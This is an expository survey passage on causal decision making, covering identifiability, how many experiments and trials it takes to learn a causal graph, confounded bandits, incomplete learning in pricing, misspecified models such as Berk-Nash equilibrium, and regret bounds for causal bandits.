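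An effect can sometimes be identified despite a hidden common cause. Suppose smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and a hidden trait directly affects smoking and cancer but not tar. The effects of smoking on tar and of tar on cancer are then both identifiable, and combining them gives the effect of smoking on cancer.

Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that the three rules of do-calculus are enough to derive every effect that is identifiable from observational data. So if no sequence of these rules removes the do-operator from an expression, the decision maker needs an experiment or further assumptions.

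This guarantee applies to records that cover all the observed variables together. Kivva and colleagues show that it can fail when each dataset covers only some of the variables. In their example, X causes W, Z causes T, and a hidden variable affects both X and Z. One dataset covers X and Z, another X and T, and a third Z and W. The three datasets determine the joint distribution of W and T, but no sequence of do-calculus steps derives it from them.

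In the two-valued case that Kivva and colleagues use for their proof, the correlation between W and T equals the X–T correlation times the Z–W correlation, divided by the X–Z correlation. If these are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the W–T correlation is 0.05. The formula is undefined when X and Z are uncorrelated, because it divides by zero, but the W–T correlation is then zero. Do-calculus can only produce a single formula built from sums, products and ratios, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no such formula works in every case. A decision maker who pools partial records may therefore be able to learn more than do-calculus suggests.

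### How many experiments it takes to find the graph

An agent who doesn't know the causal graph can randomise variables and see what changes. Eberhardt and colleagues proved in 2004 that N − 1 experiments, each randomising one variable, are enough to identify any graph on N variables when N is more than two. The proof uses the fact that the variables that change when X is randomised are effects of X. It also uses the associations among the remaining variables to find which of them are directly linked, though these associations don't always reveal the direction.

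Suppose that Z causes Y and both cause X, and that she experiments in the least helpful order. She first randomises X, and neither Y nor Z changes, so X causes neither of them. She then randomises Y, and X changes but Z does not. Y and Z are directly linked and Y does not cause Z, so Z must cause Y. By the same argument, Z causes X. Y must also cause X directly, because it cannot affect X through Z. She has now identified every direction in the graph with two experiments, having learned none of them from observation.

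Randomising a variable can also hide what causes it. If an experimenter randomises X and Y does not change, either Y causes X or the two are unrelated. She can't tell which from this experiment, because randomising X removes any effect of Y on X. With N variables, no strategy that randomises one at a time can guarantee identifying the causal structure in fewer than N − 1 experiments, even if it chooses each experiment in light of earlier results. Fewer experiments would leave at least two variables that were never randomised, and the direction of an arrow between them may remain unknown.

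Still, this takes far fewer experiments than the textbook method of varying one factor while holding all the others fixed. Eberhardt and colleagues calculate that for ten genes with three levels of expression each, the textbook method could take 295,245 experiments, while theirs takes nine.

She needs even fewer experiments if she can randomise many variables at once. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2005) gives the number for N variables as log₂(N) + 1, rounded down. It is enough to test each pair of variables once with exactly one of the two randomised, and once with neither. With eight variables, she can randomise numbers 1 to 4, then 1, 2, 5 and 6, then 1, 3, 5 and 7, so that every pair has exactly one variable randomised at least once. She then observes all eight without randomising any, which makes four experiments,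 compared with seven if she randomised one variable at a time. For 1,000 variables, she needs 10 experiments instead of 999.

Hidden common causes make the problem harder. The 2005 paper conjectures that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂(N) multi-variable ones, would then suffice. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (2013), however, gives an example in which even exhaustive experimentation leaves the structure underdetermined. This may matter less to a decision maker than to a scientist. If every intervention she could make would have the same result under two mechanisms, each intervention also has the same value to her under both.

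The counts above are for the worst case. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies the average case, with randomly chosen single-variable interventions and an assumption that allows hidden common causes. In dense random graphs, the expected share of arrows the learner gets backwards shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. In sparse random graphs, the expected share may not shrink, but the actual share varies less and less from one graph to the next.

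### How many trials it takes

All of these counts assume that each experiment yields unlimited data. Eberhardt and colleagues call their bounds "combinatorial rather than statistical" and add that the statistical issues are critical in practice.

*Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) gives a simple bound for chain reactions, in which blocking one component stops everything downstream of it. The learner blocks each of N components n times. If another component never activates while component i is blocked, she concludes that it is downstream of i. She can be wrong only about a component that is not downstream and stayed inactive by chance. If each such component activates with probability at least q, then

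probability of any error ≤ N(N − 1) × e^(−qn)

With ten components and q = 0.5, 15 trials per component (150 in total) keep the probability of error below 5%. If q is 0.1, each component needs 75 trials. The number of trials per component grows with the logarithm of the number of components, so at q = 0.5, going from ten components to a hundred raises it only from 15 to 25.

This is a number of trials that suffices. Xu and Zhang prove a lower bound, which no method can beat however cleverly it picks its next intervention. Their learner studies a linear system with Gaussian noise and no hidden common causes. In each trial she either observes or sets one variable. She stops when she is ready to report the graph and the strength of every arrow, and she must get the graph right and every strength within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Then

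average number of trials ≥ kl(1 − δ, δ) / C

The numerator is the amount of evidence she needs, which equals (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ). This is about 2.65 nats for a 5% risk of error and 4.50 nats for a 1% risk.

C is the most evidence per trial, on average, that she can guarantee against every wrong model by choosing the best mix of interventions. The guarantee for a given mix is the average evidence per trial against the wrong model that is hardest to rule out with that mix. A model counts as wrong if it has a different graph or if some arrow's strength is off by at least 2ε. The factor of 2 is needed because a single estimate could be within ε of two models that are less than 2ε apart.

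The same reasoning applies to the vaccine problem with only the chain and common-cause models. If the chain is true and L and W are the only options, the best plan uses only L, which yields about 0.30 nats per trial. A learner who wants at most a 5% risk of error under either model then needs just under nine trials on average, and about fifteen for a 1% risk. The new substance is a much better experiment, because a single active gene B would prove the chain. After three trials without an active B, the risk of wrongly rejecting the chain would be only 1.6%.

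Weak effects take many trials to detect. Suppose setting X to 2 shifts Y by 0.3 on average, and the noise in Y has variance 1. Each trial provides at most 0.3²/2 = 0.045 nats of evidence that the arrow from X to Y exists, so a learner with a 5% risk of error needs at least 59 trials on average. If the effect were half as large, this minimum would be about four times as high.

Xu and Zhang also give an algorithm, FOCUS, whose average number of trials grows with ln(1/δ) at the same rate as the lower bound, up to a constant factor. In simulations with five to seven variables, it was slightly slower than three other methods at first but soon overtook them. It often found the right graph well before its estimates of the causal strengths settled, and choosing an action usually requires both.

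A learner with few trials may do better to observe than to experiment. *DODO* (Gregorini, Boldrini and Valerio, 2025) simulates an agent that first observes a linear system and then sets each variable in turn to an extreme value. The agent recovered the causal graph more accurately than methods that only observe, except when it had very few trials.

### When these limits affect a choice

A decision maker doesn't need to know the causal graph to choose among options she can try. If she assigns options at random, each trial of option a is a draw from P(c | do(a)), whatever the graph is and even if there are hidden causes. With enough trials of every option, she can learn which one is best on average.

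She may not be able to try them all. With ten genes, each of which she can switch on, switch off or leave alone, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 options. If there are no hidden common causes, nine experiments identify the graph, and the truncated factorisation formula then gives the effect of every option from observational data. (Whether this also lowers her regret is a separate question, because the experiments themselves can be costly.)

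If a decision maker has only observational records, Markov equivalence or hidden common causes can prevent her from identifying the best choice, as they did for the biologist and Cheryl. Even an experienced experimenter faces the same problem when a new option appears, as with the new substance in the vaccine problem.

Past trials can also become misleading when the world changes. If gene B becomes less responsive to gene A, a learner who knows the graph and which link changed only has to re-estimate one set of probabilities, while a learner who knows only the payoffs has to retry every option that might depend on that link.

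### The greedy casino

Trying every option can also fail to find the best available plan if the list of options is too short. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with a casino that has two models of slot machine. Which model a gambler is inclined to play depends on whether he is drunk and whether the machine is blinking. The gamblers don't know this, but the casino does, and its machines detect both conditions. A machine pays out 10% or 20% of the time to a gambler who was inclined to choose it, and 40% or 50% of the time to one who was not.

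The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors recruit gamblers, send each to a random machine and find that both models of machine pay exactly 30%. But gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time. Half of the inspectors' gamblers got the machine they were inclined to play, so the payout rate x from playing the other machine must satisfy 0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × x, which gives x = 0.45.

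| How the gambler chooses | Payout rate |
|---|---|
| Follows his inclination | 15% |
| Tosses a coin | 30% |
| Goes against his inclination | 45% |

An ordinary bandit algorithm compares P(win | do(machine 1)) with P(win | do(machine 2)). Both are 0.30, so it never finds anything better than a coin toss, however much it plays. Bareinboim and colleagues propose a different rule. A gambler inclined towards machine x should choose the machine a that maximises

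E(Y_a | X = x)

This is the average payout Y that gamblers inclined to play machine x would get if they played machine a. When a is the same as x, it is the average payout observed on the casino floor. When a is the other machine, one can calculate it from the observed and randomised payouts, as above. With three or more machines, that calculation generally has too many unknowns, but one can instead measure the quantity by stopping each gambler just before he plays, recording his intended choice and then randomising which machine he plays. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the term realizability for whether physical operations can produce samples of a counterfactual quantity like this one.

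Causal Thompson Sampling adapts a standard algorithm that keeps a probability distribution for each machine's payout rate, draws a value from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. The causal version keeps separate distributions for each inclination the player might have. It takes the payouts for following the player's inclination from the observational data, so it mainly has to learn the payouts for going against it. It also scales down the draw for whichever machine currently looks worse.

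Bareinboim and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each, and measured regret against a player who could see both hidden conditions:

| Algorithm | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 150.47 |
| Thompson sampling that also records the inclination | 11.03 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 |

The first figure is expected, since a player who wins 30% of the time instead of 45% wins 150 fewer times in 1,000 plays. Recording the inclination accounts for more than nine tenths of the improvement. The observational data and the scaling of draws account for the rest.

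In a second version of the casino, the randomised payouts are 35% for machine 1 and 37.5% for machine 2, so a payoff learner would settle on machine 2. Gamblers inclined towards machine 2 win only 15% of the time on it but would win 30% on machine 1. Those inclined towards machine 1 win 40% on it but would win 60% on machine 2. The best plan is again to go against one's inclination, which pays out 45% on average. Regret was 83.56 for ordinary Thompson sampling, 13.39 for Thompson sampling with the inclination recorded, and 4.71 for the causal algorithm.

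In both versions, the randomised trial correctly identifies the effect of sending everyone to a given machine, but it did not test the option of playing the machine you were not going to play. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) proves why the algorithm works, gives conditions on the graph under which acting on the inclination is no better than ignoring it, and extends the method to sequences of actions.

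The method needs an honest record of which machine the gambler is inclined to play before he acts. If he learned the rule and began to want the other machine from the start, his inclination would no longer carry the same information about the hidden conditions. An automated system that relies on a person's intuition may also need to limit how often it asks, so the 2026 introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues includes an algorithm that learns the best plan under such a limit.

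## Proofs that a rational learner may never find out

In the casino, a payoff learner could play both machines forever and still miss the best plan. In other problems, a learner who chooses for the payoff rather than the evidence may miss the best option because she settles on one that gives her no more evidence about what she still doesn't know.

### Giving up on an option

*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) traces this line of work in economics to *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974). Rothschild's seller has a finite set of prices and treats them as the arms of a bandit problem. She discounts future profit, valuing it less the later it comes. Rothschild showed that the seller may never get complete information about demand, even if she follows the best possible plan.

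Suppose she can charge one of two prices, and sales at one are not evidence about sales at the other. She tries the higher price and several customers refuse. Each refusal lowers her estimate of how well that price sells, until another trial costs more than she expects to gain from it later. She then switches to the lower price and gets no further evidence about the higher one, so her estimate of it never recovers.

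If 60% of customers would buy at the higher price, the first five will still all refuse about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). A seller who gives up after five initial refusals will therefore sometimes abandon the better price for good. Her plan may still be rational, because one with more trials could have a lower expected value.

### An uninformative price

A seller who can charge any price can get stuck too. Suppose she has no costs and knows that average sales at price p are either 10 − p (the steep curve) or 7 − 0.5p (the flat curve). The curves cross at p = 6.

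| | Steep curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Best price | 5 | 7 |
| Profit at the best price | 25 | 24.5 |
| Average sales at price 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Profit at price 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Loss per period at price 6 | 1 | 0.5 |

If q is her probability for the steep curve, her expected profit is

p × [q(10 − p) + (1 − q)(7 − 0.5p)]

which is highest at p = (7 + 3q)/(1 + q). With q = 1/3, this is exactly 6. At that price she expects average sales of 4 whichever curve is true. If sales also vary around the average in the same way under both curves, no sales figure can change her odds. She starts the next period with the same belief and charges 6 again. After 1,000 periods she has lost 1,000 units of profit if the steep curve is true and 500 if the flat one is, and her sales forecasts have been right throughout.

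Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative and the belief that leads to it confounding. A seller can end up at the confounding belief without starting there. In their main example, the probability that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The curves cross at a price of 1, and the confounding belief again assigns probability 1/3 to the steeper curve. They prove that if the seller always maximises her current expected profit, her belief can approach this value but never cross it.

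Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/2 for the steep curve. Her belief must eventually settle at 1/3, where she is stuck, or at 1. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals her current one, so if x is the probability of ending at 1/3, then 1/2 = x × 1/3 + (1 − x) × 1, which gives x = 3/4. If the flat curve is true, she is certain to get stuck, and if the steep one is true, she gets stuck half the time.

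In the simulations by Harrison and colleagues, the average loss after 500 customers was about 27 times the profit per customer that a seller who knows the curve would expect, and it was still growing steadily. The same rule worked well with two S-shaped curves that cross at a price of 0.95, where sales can't show which curve is the true one. The seller never charges that price, because her best price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as her belief changes. Her loss levelled off at about four times the informed seller's expected profit per customer.

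### What patience changes

These sellers look only one period ahead. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, considered a seller who plans over an infinite future with discounting and may charge any price in a range. He showed that for some pairs of linear demand curves, even the optimal plan leads to the uninformative price with positive probability. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, covered a much broader class of problems. They proved that beliefs converge under general conditions, but that the optimal plan leads to complete learning only in some problems.

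In the pricing example, whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how much the seller discounts future profit. Suppose the seller with belief 1/3 tries a price of 7 for one period. This lowers her expected profit for that period by 2/3, from 24 to 23.33. The evidence she gets is weak, because average sales at that price are 3 under one curve and 3.5 under the other, while sales vary around the true curve with a standard deviation of 1. If she then always charges the best price for her new belief, the trial raises her expected profit by about 0.04 per period, so she needs about 17 periods to recover the cost.

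If she values next period's profit at 95% of this period's, her future periods together count as much as 19 present ones, so the trial is worth making. At 90% they count as much as nine, and this trial alone isn't worth making, although a longer series might be. Smaller price changes don't lower the cost of a given amount of evidence, because the cost and the evidence both shrink with the square of the change. If sales at a given price hardly varied, one trial would reveal the curve and add 2/3 of a unit to profit in every later period.

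A seller who doesn't discount at all should always experiment in this example, because the cost of finding out is limited and the loss from not knowing grows forever. Harrison and colleagues give two simple rules that exploit this:

- In the first, the seller never charges a price too close to the uninformative one. When she stayed at least 0.2 away from it, her loss levelled off at about seven customers' worth of profit, even over 10,000 customers.
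- In the second, she charges the best current price unless her belief comes close to the confounding one, and then switches to a test price. With the best settings, she lost about four customers' worth over 2,000 customers.

They prove that under either rule the total loss stays below a constant, however long she sells. They also prove that a seller who fails to learn the true curve loses profit in proportion to time, unless the uninformative price is the best one. So low regret here requires learning the mechanism, whereas in some causal bandits low regret conflicts with finding the parents of the reward. Both rules require the seller to know where the curves cross, which is easy when she is considering only two.

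A changing market may not correct a monopolist's bad belief. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* studies a monopolist whose demand curve switches at random, and finds two very different kinds of optimal behaviour. Depending on how heavily she discounts future profits and how often demand switches, she either experiments a great deal and tracks demand well, or experiments moderately, tracks it poorly and eventually uses only some of her possible actions.

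A learner loses nothing by making an uninformative choice that is best under every model she considers, as long as her options and aims stay the same. In the vaccine problem, W is such a choice once gene A is worth nothing.

### When every model considered is wrong

All these learners had the true model among their candidates. Halpern and colleagues' colonial governor did not, and his bounty had a result he had thought impossible. Many wrong models never lead to such a surprise, because under them everything that happens is possible and only the probabilities are wrong. A Bayesian whose candidate models are all wrong in this way keeps updating as usual and comes to believe the one that fits best, and her own actions can affect which one that is.

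Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where this process can come to rest. Let σ(x) be how often she chooses option x, Q(y | x) the true probability of outcome y, and Q_θ(y | x) its probability under model θ. When she has no private information, the misfit of θ is

K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × [ Σ Q(y | x) × ln( Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x) ) ]

with the outer sum over options and the inner one over outcomes. This is the average evidence per period against θ, in nats, when she compares it with the truth. Her behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given her beliefs, and if she believes only in models with the smallest misfit given σ. Options she never chooses have zero weight in the sum, so a model can be badly wrong about them at no cost to its fit.

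At least one such equilibrium provably exists under mild conditions. If a learner's behaviour converges, it converges to one of these equilibria. The same definition covers games, where each player's behaviour also affects the data the others see.

Their monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. She believes that sales are a − bp plus noise, where p is the price, a is between 33 and 40, and b is between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits average sales at both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, and she ruled out both values in advance.

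If she always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3p. It predicts sales of 10 at the high price, worth 100, so she wants to switch. If she always charges 10, several lines fit perfectly, but all of them make the low price look better. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other one. She then believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3, so both prices seem to bring in 66.67. She keeps trying the high price forever but never learns that it brings in only 20. More experimentation wouldn't help, because the problem is the range of models she is willing to consider.

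Another of their examples comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so her feedback has no effect. She ignores regression to the mean, because she believes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of her feedback. Students tend to do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one, and she attributes the improvement to her criticism and the decline to her praise.

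Honest feedback would mean praising the better half of the performances. Suppose that dishonest feedback (criticising a good performance or praising a bad one) lowers her utility by twice the performance's distance from the average. In equilibrium she praises only about the top 19%. The students she criticises improve by 0.33 on average, and those she praises get worse by 1.43. These are the true averages, and they match her beliefs exactly. If she allowed for the possibility that the first performance does not carry over to the second, she would learn that her feedback has no effect.

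Some wrong models still lead to the right decision. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who faces a progressive tax but thinks the tax on each extra unit of income is the same at every income level. If he fits a straight line to his tax bills, he learns the correct average marginal rate near the income he earns, so he works the right amount. If he instead mistakes his average rate for his marginal rate, he overestimates the pay from extra work and works too much.

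### Fitting a wrong causal graph to good data

In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2016), the decision maker has the wrong causal graph but unlimited data on how the variables behave in the long run. He estimates the probability of each variable given its parents in his graph and multiplies these probabilities together. The estimates are correct, but their product can misrepresent what his actions do.

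*Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) gives an example called the dieter's dilemma. A man decides each day whether to take a dietary supplement. He is healthy half the time, whether or not he takes it. A chemical in his blood is abnormal only when he is unhealthy and has not taken the supplement. The true causal graph is supplement → chemical ← health, but he believes it is supplement → chemical → health. Good health is worth 1 to him and the supplement costs k. Since the supplement doesn't affect his health, he should never take it.

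Suppose k is 0.4 and he takes the supplement on a quarter of days. Over 1,000 days he will see, on average:

| | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Took the supplement | 125 days, chemical normal | 125 days, chemical normal |
| Did not take it | 375 days, chemical normal | 375 days, chemical abnormal |

He was healthy on 500 of the 625 days when the chemical was normal, or 80%, and on none of the days when it was abnormal. The chemical is always normal with the supplement and normal half the time without it. Through his graph, he concludes that his probability of good health is

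- with the supplement: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
- without it: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

The difference, 0.4, equals the cost, so he is indifferent and has no reason to change how often he takes the supplement. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, since the man's behaviour is optimal given beliefs that depend on his behaviour. If he took the supplement more often, there would be more unhealthy days with a normal chemical level, and the supplement would look less useful. If he takes it on a share s of days, its perceived benefit is 1/(2(1 + s)). Setting this equal to the cost k gives s = (1 − 2k)/(2k) for costs between 0.25 and 0.5. He takes the supplement every day if it costs less than 0.25 and never takes it if it costs more than 0.5. His average loss is largest, at 0.25 per day, when the supplement costs 0.25.

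His experience seems to support his view. The supplement does keep the chemical normal, and he is healthier on days when it is normal. His average forecast is also correct, since he expects a health rate of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5 and gets 0.5. Spiegler (2016), in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?*, proves that forecasts from a subjective graph are never systematically biased if and only if the graph is "perfect", meaning it has no v-structures. The dieter's graph has none, so he is not disappointed on average, even though he is wrong about both of his options.

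The same table contradicts his belief, because he was healthy on half the days with the supplement and half the days without it. A payoff learner who kept only those two averages would stop buying it. Spiegler suggests that the dieter doesn't make this comparison because his graph leads him to look at other correlations, or because data on health are harder to get than data on the chemical. In this example, having no causal model is better than having a wrong one. With a small sample, though, a payoff learner could also conclude by chance that a useless supplement works.

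In this framework, missing or reversed arrows can distort beliefs. A graph that only adds arrows to the true one never does, according to Spiegler's 2014 draft, because with unlimited data the decision maker finds that the extra arrows make no difference. Spiegler also applies the dieter's mistake to fiscal policy. In his example, government spending and low growth together cause high public debt, but a government that believes debt causes low growth may choose austerity for no benefit.

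### Which errors last

Several later papers study when errors like these persist and how much loss they cause. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) finds that the setting of a decision can protect someone who mistakes an effect for a cause. In *Behavioral Causal Inference*, Spiegler derives upper bounds on the loss from controlling for the wrong variables when estimating the effect of one's actions.

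Competition may also remove some errors. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) compares how well groups of people with different models do. In games, people with the correct model can do better than people with a wrong one when most people hold the correct model, but worse when most hold the wrong one. The paper proves that this reversal cannot happen when each person faces a decision problem alone.

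Learning can be much more fragile when people learn from one another's choices. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) contrasts a result by Bohren and Hauser, in which people still learn despite small errors in their models, with one by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, in which slightly misunderstanding other people's preferences can make learning fail. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) considers people who are wrong about how they come to observe others' choices. They may take a missing observation as a sign that someone made a particular choice. Even arbitrarily small errors of this kind can prevent learning, although the result leaves open whether, for any given way of sampling, small enough errors are harmless.

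For a single learner, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the possible long-run results when she draws a model at random from her current beliefs in each period and acts on it. With two models, A and B, the result depends on which model the data favour after each kind of action:

| Acting on A produces data that favour | Acting on B produces data that favour | In the long run she believes |
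|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | B | B |
| A | B | A or B, depending on chance |
| B | A | neither for good |

The monopolist shows how the last case arises. Suppose she considers only the lines 40 − 3p and 37 − 3.5p, with noise of variance 1. When she acts on 40 − 3p, she charges 10 and sells 2 units on average, as 37 − 3.5p predicts. When she acts on 37 − 3.5p, she charges 2 and sells 34, as 40 − 3p predicts. Each price therefore produces evidence against the line that led her to charge it, averaging 32 nats per period at the high price and 8 at the low one. The evidence against the two lines must balance over time, so she charges the high price a fifth of the time. Her profit averages 58.4, though she could earn 68 by always charging 2, and her prices keep changing however much data she collects.

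## Regret bounds when the causal graph is known

The dieter wasted his money because one arrow in his causal graph pointed the wrong way. A learner with the correct graph still has to learn the probabilities by trial. Her regret shows how much a correct graph helps, and therefore how much a learner without one could lose. The graph helps her when trying one option also gives evidence about others.

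### Many independent causes

Lattimore and colleagues give the example of a farmer whose crop depends on temperature, moisture and a soil nutrient, each of which can be high or low. Each season she can fix one of them (with heat lamps or irrigation, say) or leave all three alone. The weather sets the others independently, and she sees all three values and the harvest. After a fixed number of seasons she must choose one intervention.

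Suppose she does nothing and the season turns out warm, dry and rich in the nutrient. Each of these causes affects the crop directly and has no other link to it, so P(harvest | do(warm)) equals P(harvest | warm), and the same holds for the other two. The season therefore counts as a trial of warming the field, of drying it and of adding the nutrient, whereas a payoff learner would count it only as a trial of doing nothing.

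Lattimore and colleagues call the general problem a parallel bandit. It has N independent causes with two values each, which gives 2N + 1 options: set one cause to either value, or do nothing. Their algorithm for T rounds has four steps:

1. Do nothing for T/2 rounds and record everything.
2. For each value of each cause, average the payoffs in the rounds when that value occurred naturally.
3. Divide the other T/2 rounds equally among the values that rarely or never occurred, setting each one deliberately.
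4. Recommend the option with the highest average payoff.

The difficulty depends on how many values are rare. Let qᵢ be the probability that cause i is high. Then m(q) is the smallest whole number τ, starting from 2, such that at most τ causes have a value with probability below 1/τ. The algorithm's simple regret is at most of order

√( (m/T) × ln(NT/m) )

No algorithm can do better than order √(m/T) on every problem with the same q, and one that ignores the graph can do no better than order √(N/T) in the worst case. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the graph reduces worst-case regret by a factor of √(N/m):

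| Fifty causes | m | √(N/m) |
|---|---|---|
| Both values of every cause equally likely | 2 | 5 |
| Rarer value of every cause has probability 10% | 10 | 2.2 |
| Ten causes never take one of their values, the rest are balanced | 10 | 2.2 |
| No cause ever takes one of its values | 50 | 1 |

If regret is five times lower, the learner needs only about 1/25 as many rounds to reach the same accuracy. There is no gain in the last row, because the learner never sees the values she needs to test when she does nothing. The farmer gains little from knowing the graph, because with three causes m is 2 or 3, and the graph reduces her regret by a factor of at most 1.22.

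The lower bound holds because a learner can set only one cause at a time. If m causes each have a rare value, at least half of those values will each appear at most about 3T/m times, counting both natural occurrences and deliberate trials. If one of these raises the payoff by about √(m/T), the learner can't reliably tell which.

These bounds describe how regret scales, and the constants in the proof are large. With fifty balanced causes, the proof guarantees a simple regret below 0.1 only after about 94,000 rounds. In simulations with fifty causes, the causal algorithm did much better than a standard one when m was small, and its regret grew roughly as √m. As m approached fifty, it did worse than the standard algorithm, which drops options with low rewards and concentrates on the rest, while the causal algorithm ignores rewards until the end.

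It also spends half its rounds observing without intervening. This doesn't add to simple regret, but if the best option adds 0.3 to the payoff, 500 rounds of observation add 150 units to total regret. Lattimore and colleagues left open how to use a general causal graph while keeping total regret low.

### Causes that affect one another

In a real field, cool seasons tend to be wet. If every cool season is wet and every warm one is dry, positivity fails, as it did in the clinic's records, and we can't learn from observation what irrigation would do in a warm season.

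For graphs like this, Lattimore and colleagues reweight the results of one option to estimate another. Each trial counts towards option a with the weight

P(values of the reward's parents | a) / P(the same values under the options actually tried)

For example, in the chain version of the vaccine problem, suppose the learner knows how likely each gene is to become active under each substance, but not the payoffs from active genes. L activates both genes with probability 0.5625 and the new substance does so with probability 0.75, so a trial of L in which both become active gets a weight of 0.75/0.5625 = 1.33. Trials in which only A is active also get 1.33 (0.25/0.1875), and trials with neither active get zero. The weighted average of L's payoffs is 0.5625 × 1.33 × 200 + 0.1875 × 1.33 × 100 = 175, so the learner gets the correct value of the new substance without trying it.

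If two options lead to very different values, some weights become huge and the estimate becomes unreliable. The algorithm therefore discards the largest weights and chooses how often to try each option so that the worst estimate is as good as possible. A quantity again called m measures how hard this is, and it never exceeds the number of options. For L, W and the new substance in the chain model, m is 2. The best plan splits the trials evenly between W and the new substance, and L needs no trials of its own.

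*Regret Analysis of Bandit Problems with Causal Background Knowledge* (Lu, Meisami and colleagues, 2019) bounds total regret, and also assumes that the learner knows how each option affects the parents of the reward. The learner estimates the payoff for each combination of the parents' values and adds a bonus to the estimate if she has rarely seen that combination. She scores each option by averaging the resulting values over the combinations it might produce, then picks the option with the highest score. If the reward has n parents with k values each, her total regret after T rounds is at most of order √(kⁿT), leaving out logarithms. An ordinary bandit algorithm that treats every way of setting N variables as a separate option has a guarantee of order √((k + 1)ᴺT).

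With ten genes, of which three directly affect the payoff, there are 59,049 options but only eight combinations of values for those three parents, so the regret bound is about 86 times smaller. If the learner can set all three parents and there are no hidden common causes, she can get much of that gain more simply by ignoring the other seven genes and running an ordinary bandit algorithm on the eight settings. The method of Lu and colleagues matters most when she can influence the parents only indirectly, as when a marketer changes an email's subject line to affect whether people open it.

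Assuming that the learner knows in advance how every option affects the parents is a strong requirement, and recent work has relaxed it. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) covers problems in which an option affects the payoff only through an observed intermediate variable. The learner estimates both how each option changes that variable and the expected payoff at each of the variable's values. The method still works if a hidden variable influences both the payoff and which option people would naturally choose, because the learner's trials are interventions.

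### When setting fewer variables is better

It seems obvious that someone who can set every direct cause of the payoff should do so. In 2018 Lee and Bareinboim, in *Structural Causal Bandits*, showed that this can be a mistake. In one of their examples, a hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Z always takes the opposite value to U, X copies Z, and the payoff is 1 if X differs from U and 0 otherwise. If the learner leaves the system alone, X always differs from U and she gets 1 every time. If she sets X to either value, it differs from U only half the time and she gets 0.5 on average. Setting X cuts it off from the only variable that carries information about U. (In the casino, too, what people would naturally do carried information about hidden conditions.)

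The same graph can also favour intervening. If the payoff is X + U instead, leaving the system alone yields 1 on average and setting X to 1 yields 1.5. The graph therefore can't tell her which option is best, but it can tell her which ones are worth trying. Lee and Bareinboim call a set of variables a possibly optimal minimal intervention set if two conditions hold:

- No variable in the set is redundant. In the example, setting both Z and X is pointless, because Z affects the payoff only through X.
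- In at least one model with this graph, the best way of setting these variables beats the best way of setting any other non-redundant set.

If the reward shares no hidden common cause with any variable that affects it, directly or indirectly, the reward's parents are the only such set. Otherwise, an algorithm can find one by growing a group of variables from the reward, considering only variables that affect the reward. It adds every variable that shares a hidden common cause with one already in the group, then everything those variables affect, and repeats until the group stops growing. The variables outside the group with arrows into it form a possibly optimal set. Repeating the procedure after deleting the arrows into different sets of variables finds all such sets.

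Take the graph Z → X → payoff, with a hidden common cause of X and the payoff. The group contains X and the payoff, and Z is the only variable outside it with an arrow into it, so setting Z is a candidate. Setting X is also a candidate, because deleting the arrows into X, including the one from the hidden cause, leaves only the payoff in the group. Doing nothing is not a candidate, because its payoff is an average over the values of Z, and setting Z to its best value does at least as well.

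Lee and Bareinboim tested this graph and a larger one with five variables the learner could set. In each test, Thompson sampling chose from four different lists of options:

| Options on the list | Small graph: options | Regret after 1,000 rounds | Large graph: options | Regret after 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal sets | 4 | 16.1 | 16 | 91.4 |
| All sets without redundant variables | 5 | 21.4 | 75 | 472.4 |
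| Every set | 9 | 42.9 | 243 | 1,469.0 |
| All variables at once | 4 | 272.1 | 32 | 2,784.8 |

A learner who always sets every variable never finds the best option in either test, and her regret keeps growing in proportion to time. Lee and Bareinboim chose probabilities that made it best to leave some variables alone, so the last row doesn't show how often this happens in practice. In the other rows, a longer list leads to more regret, roughly in proportion to the number of inferior options on it.

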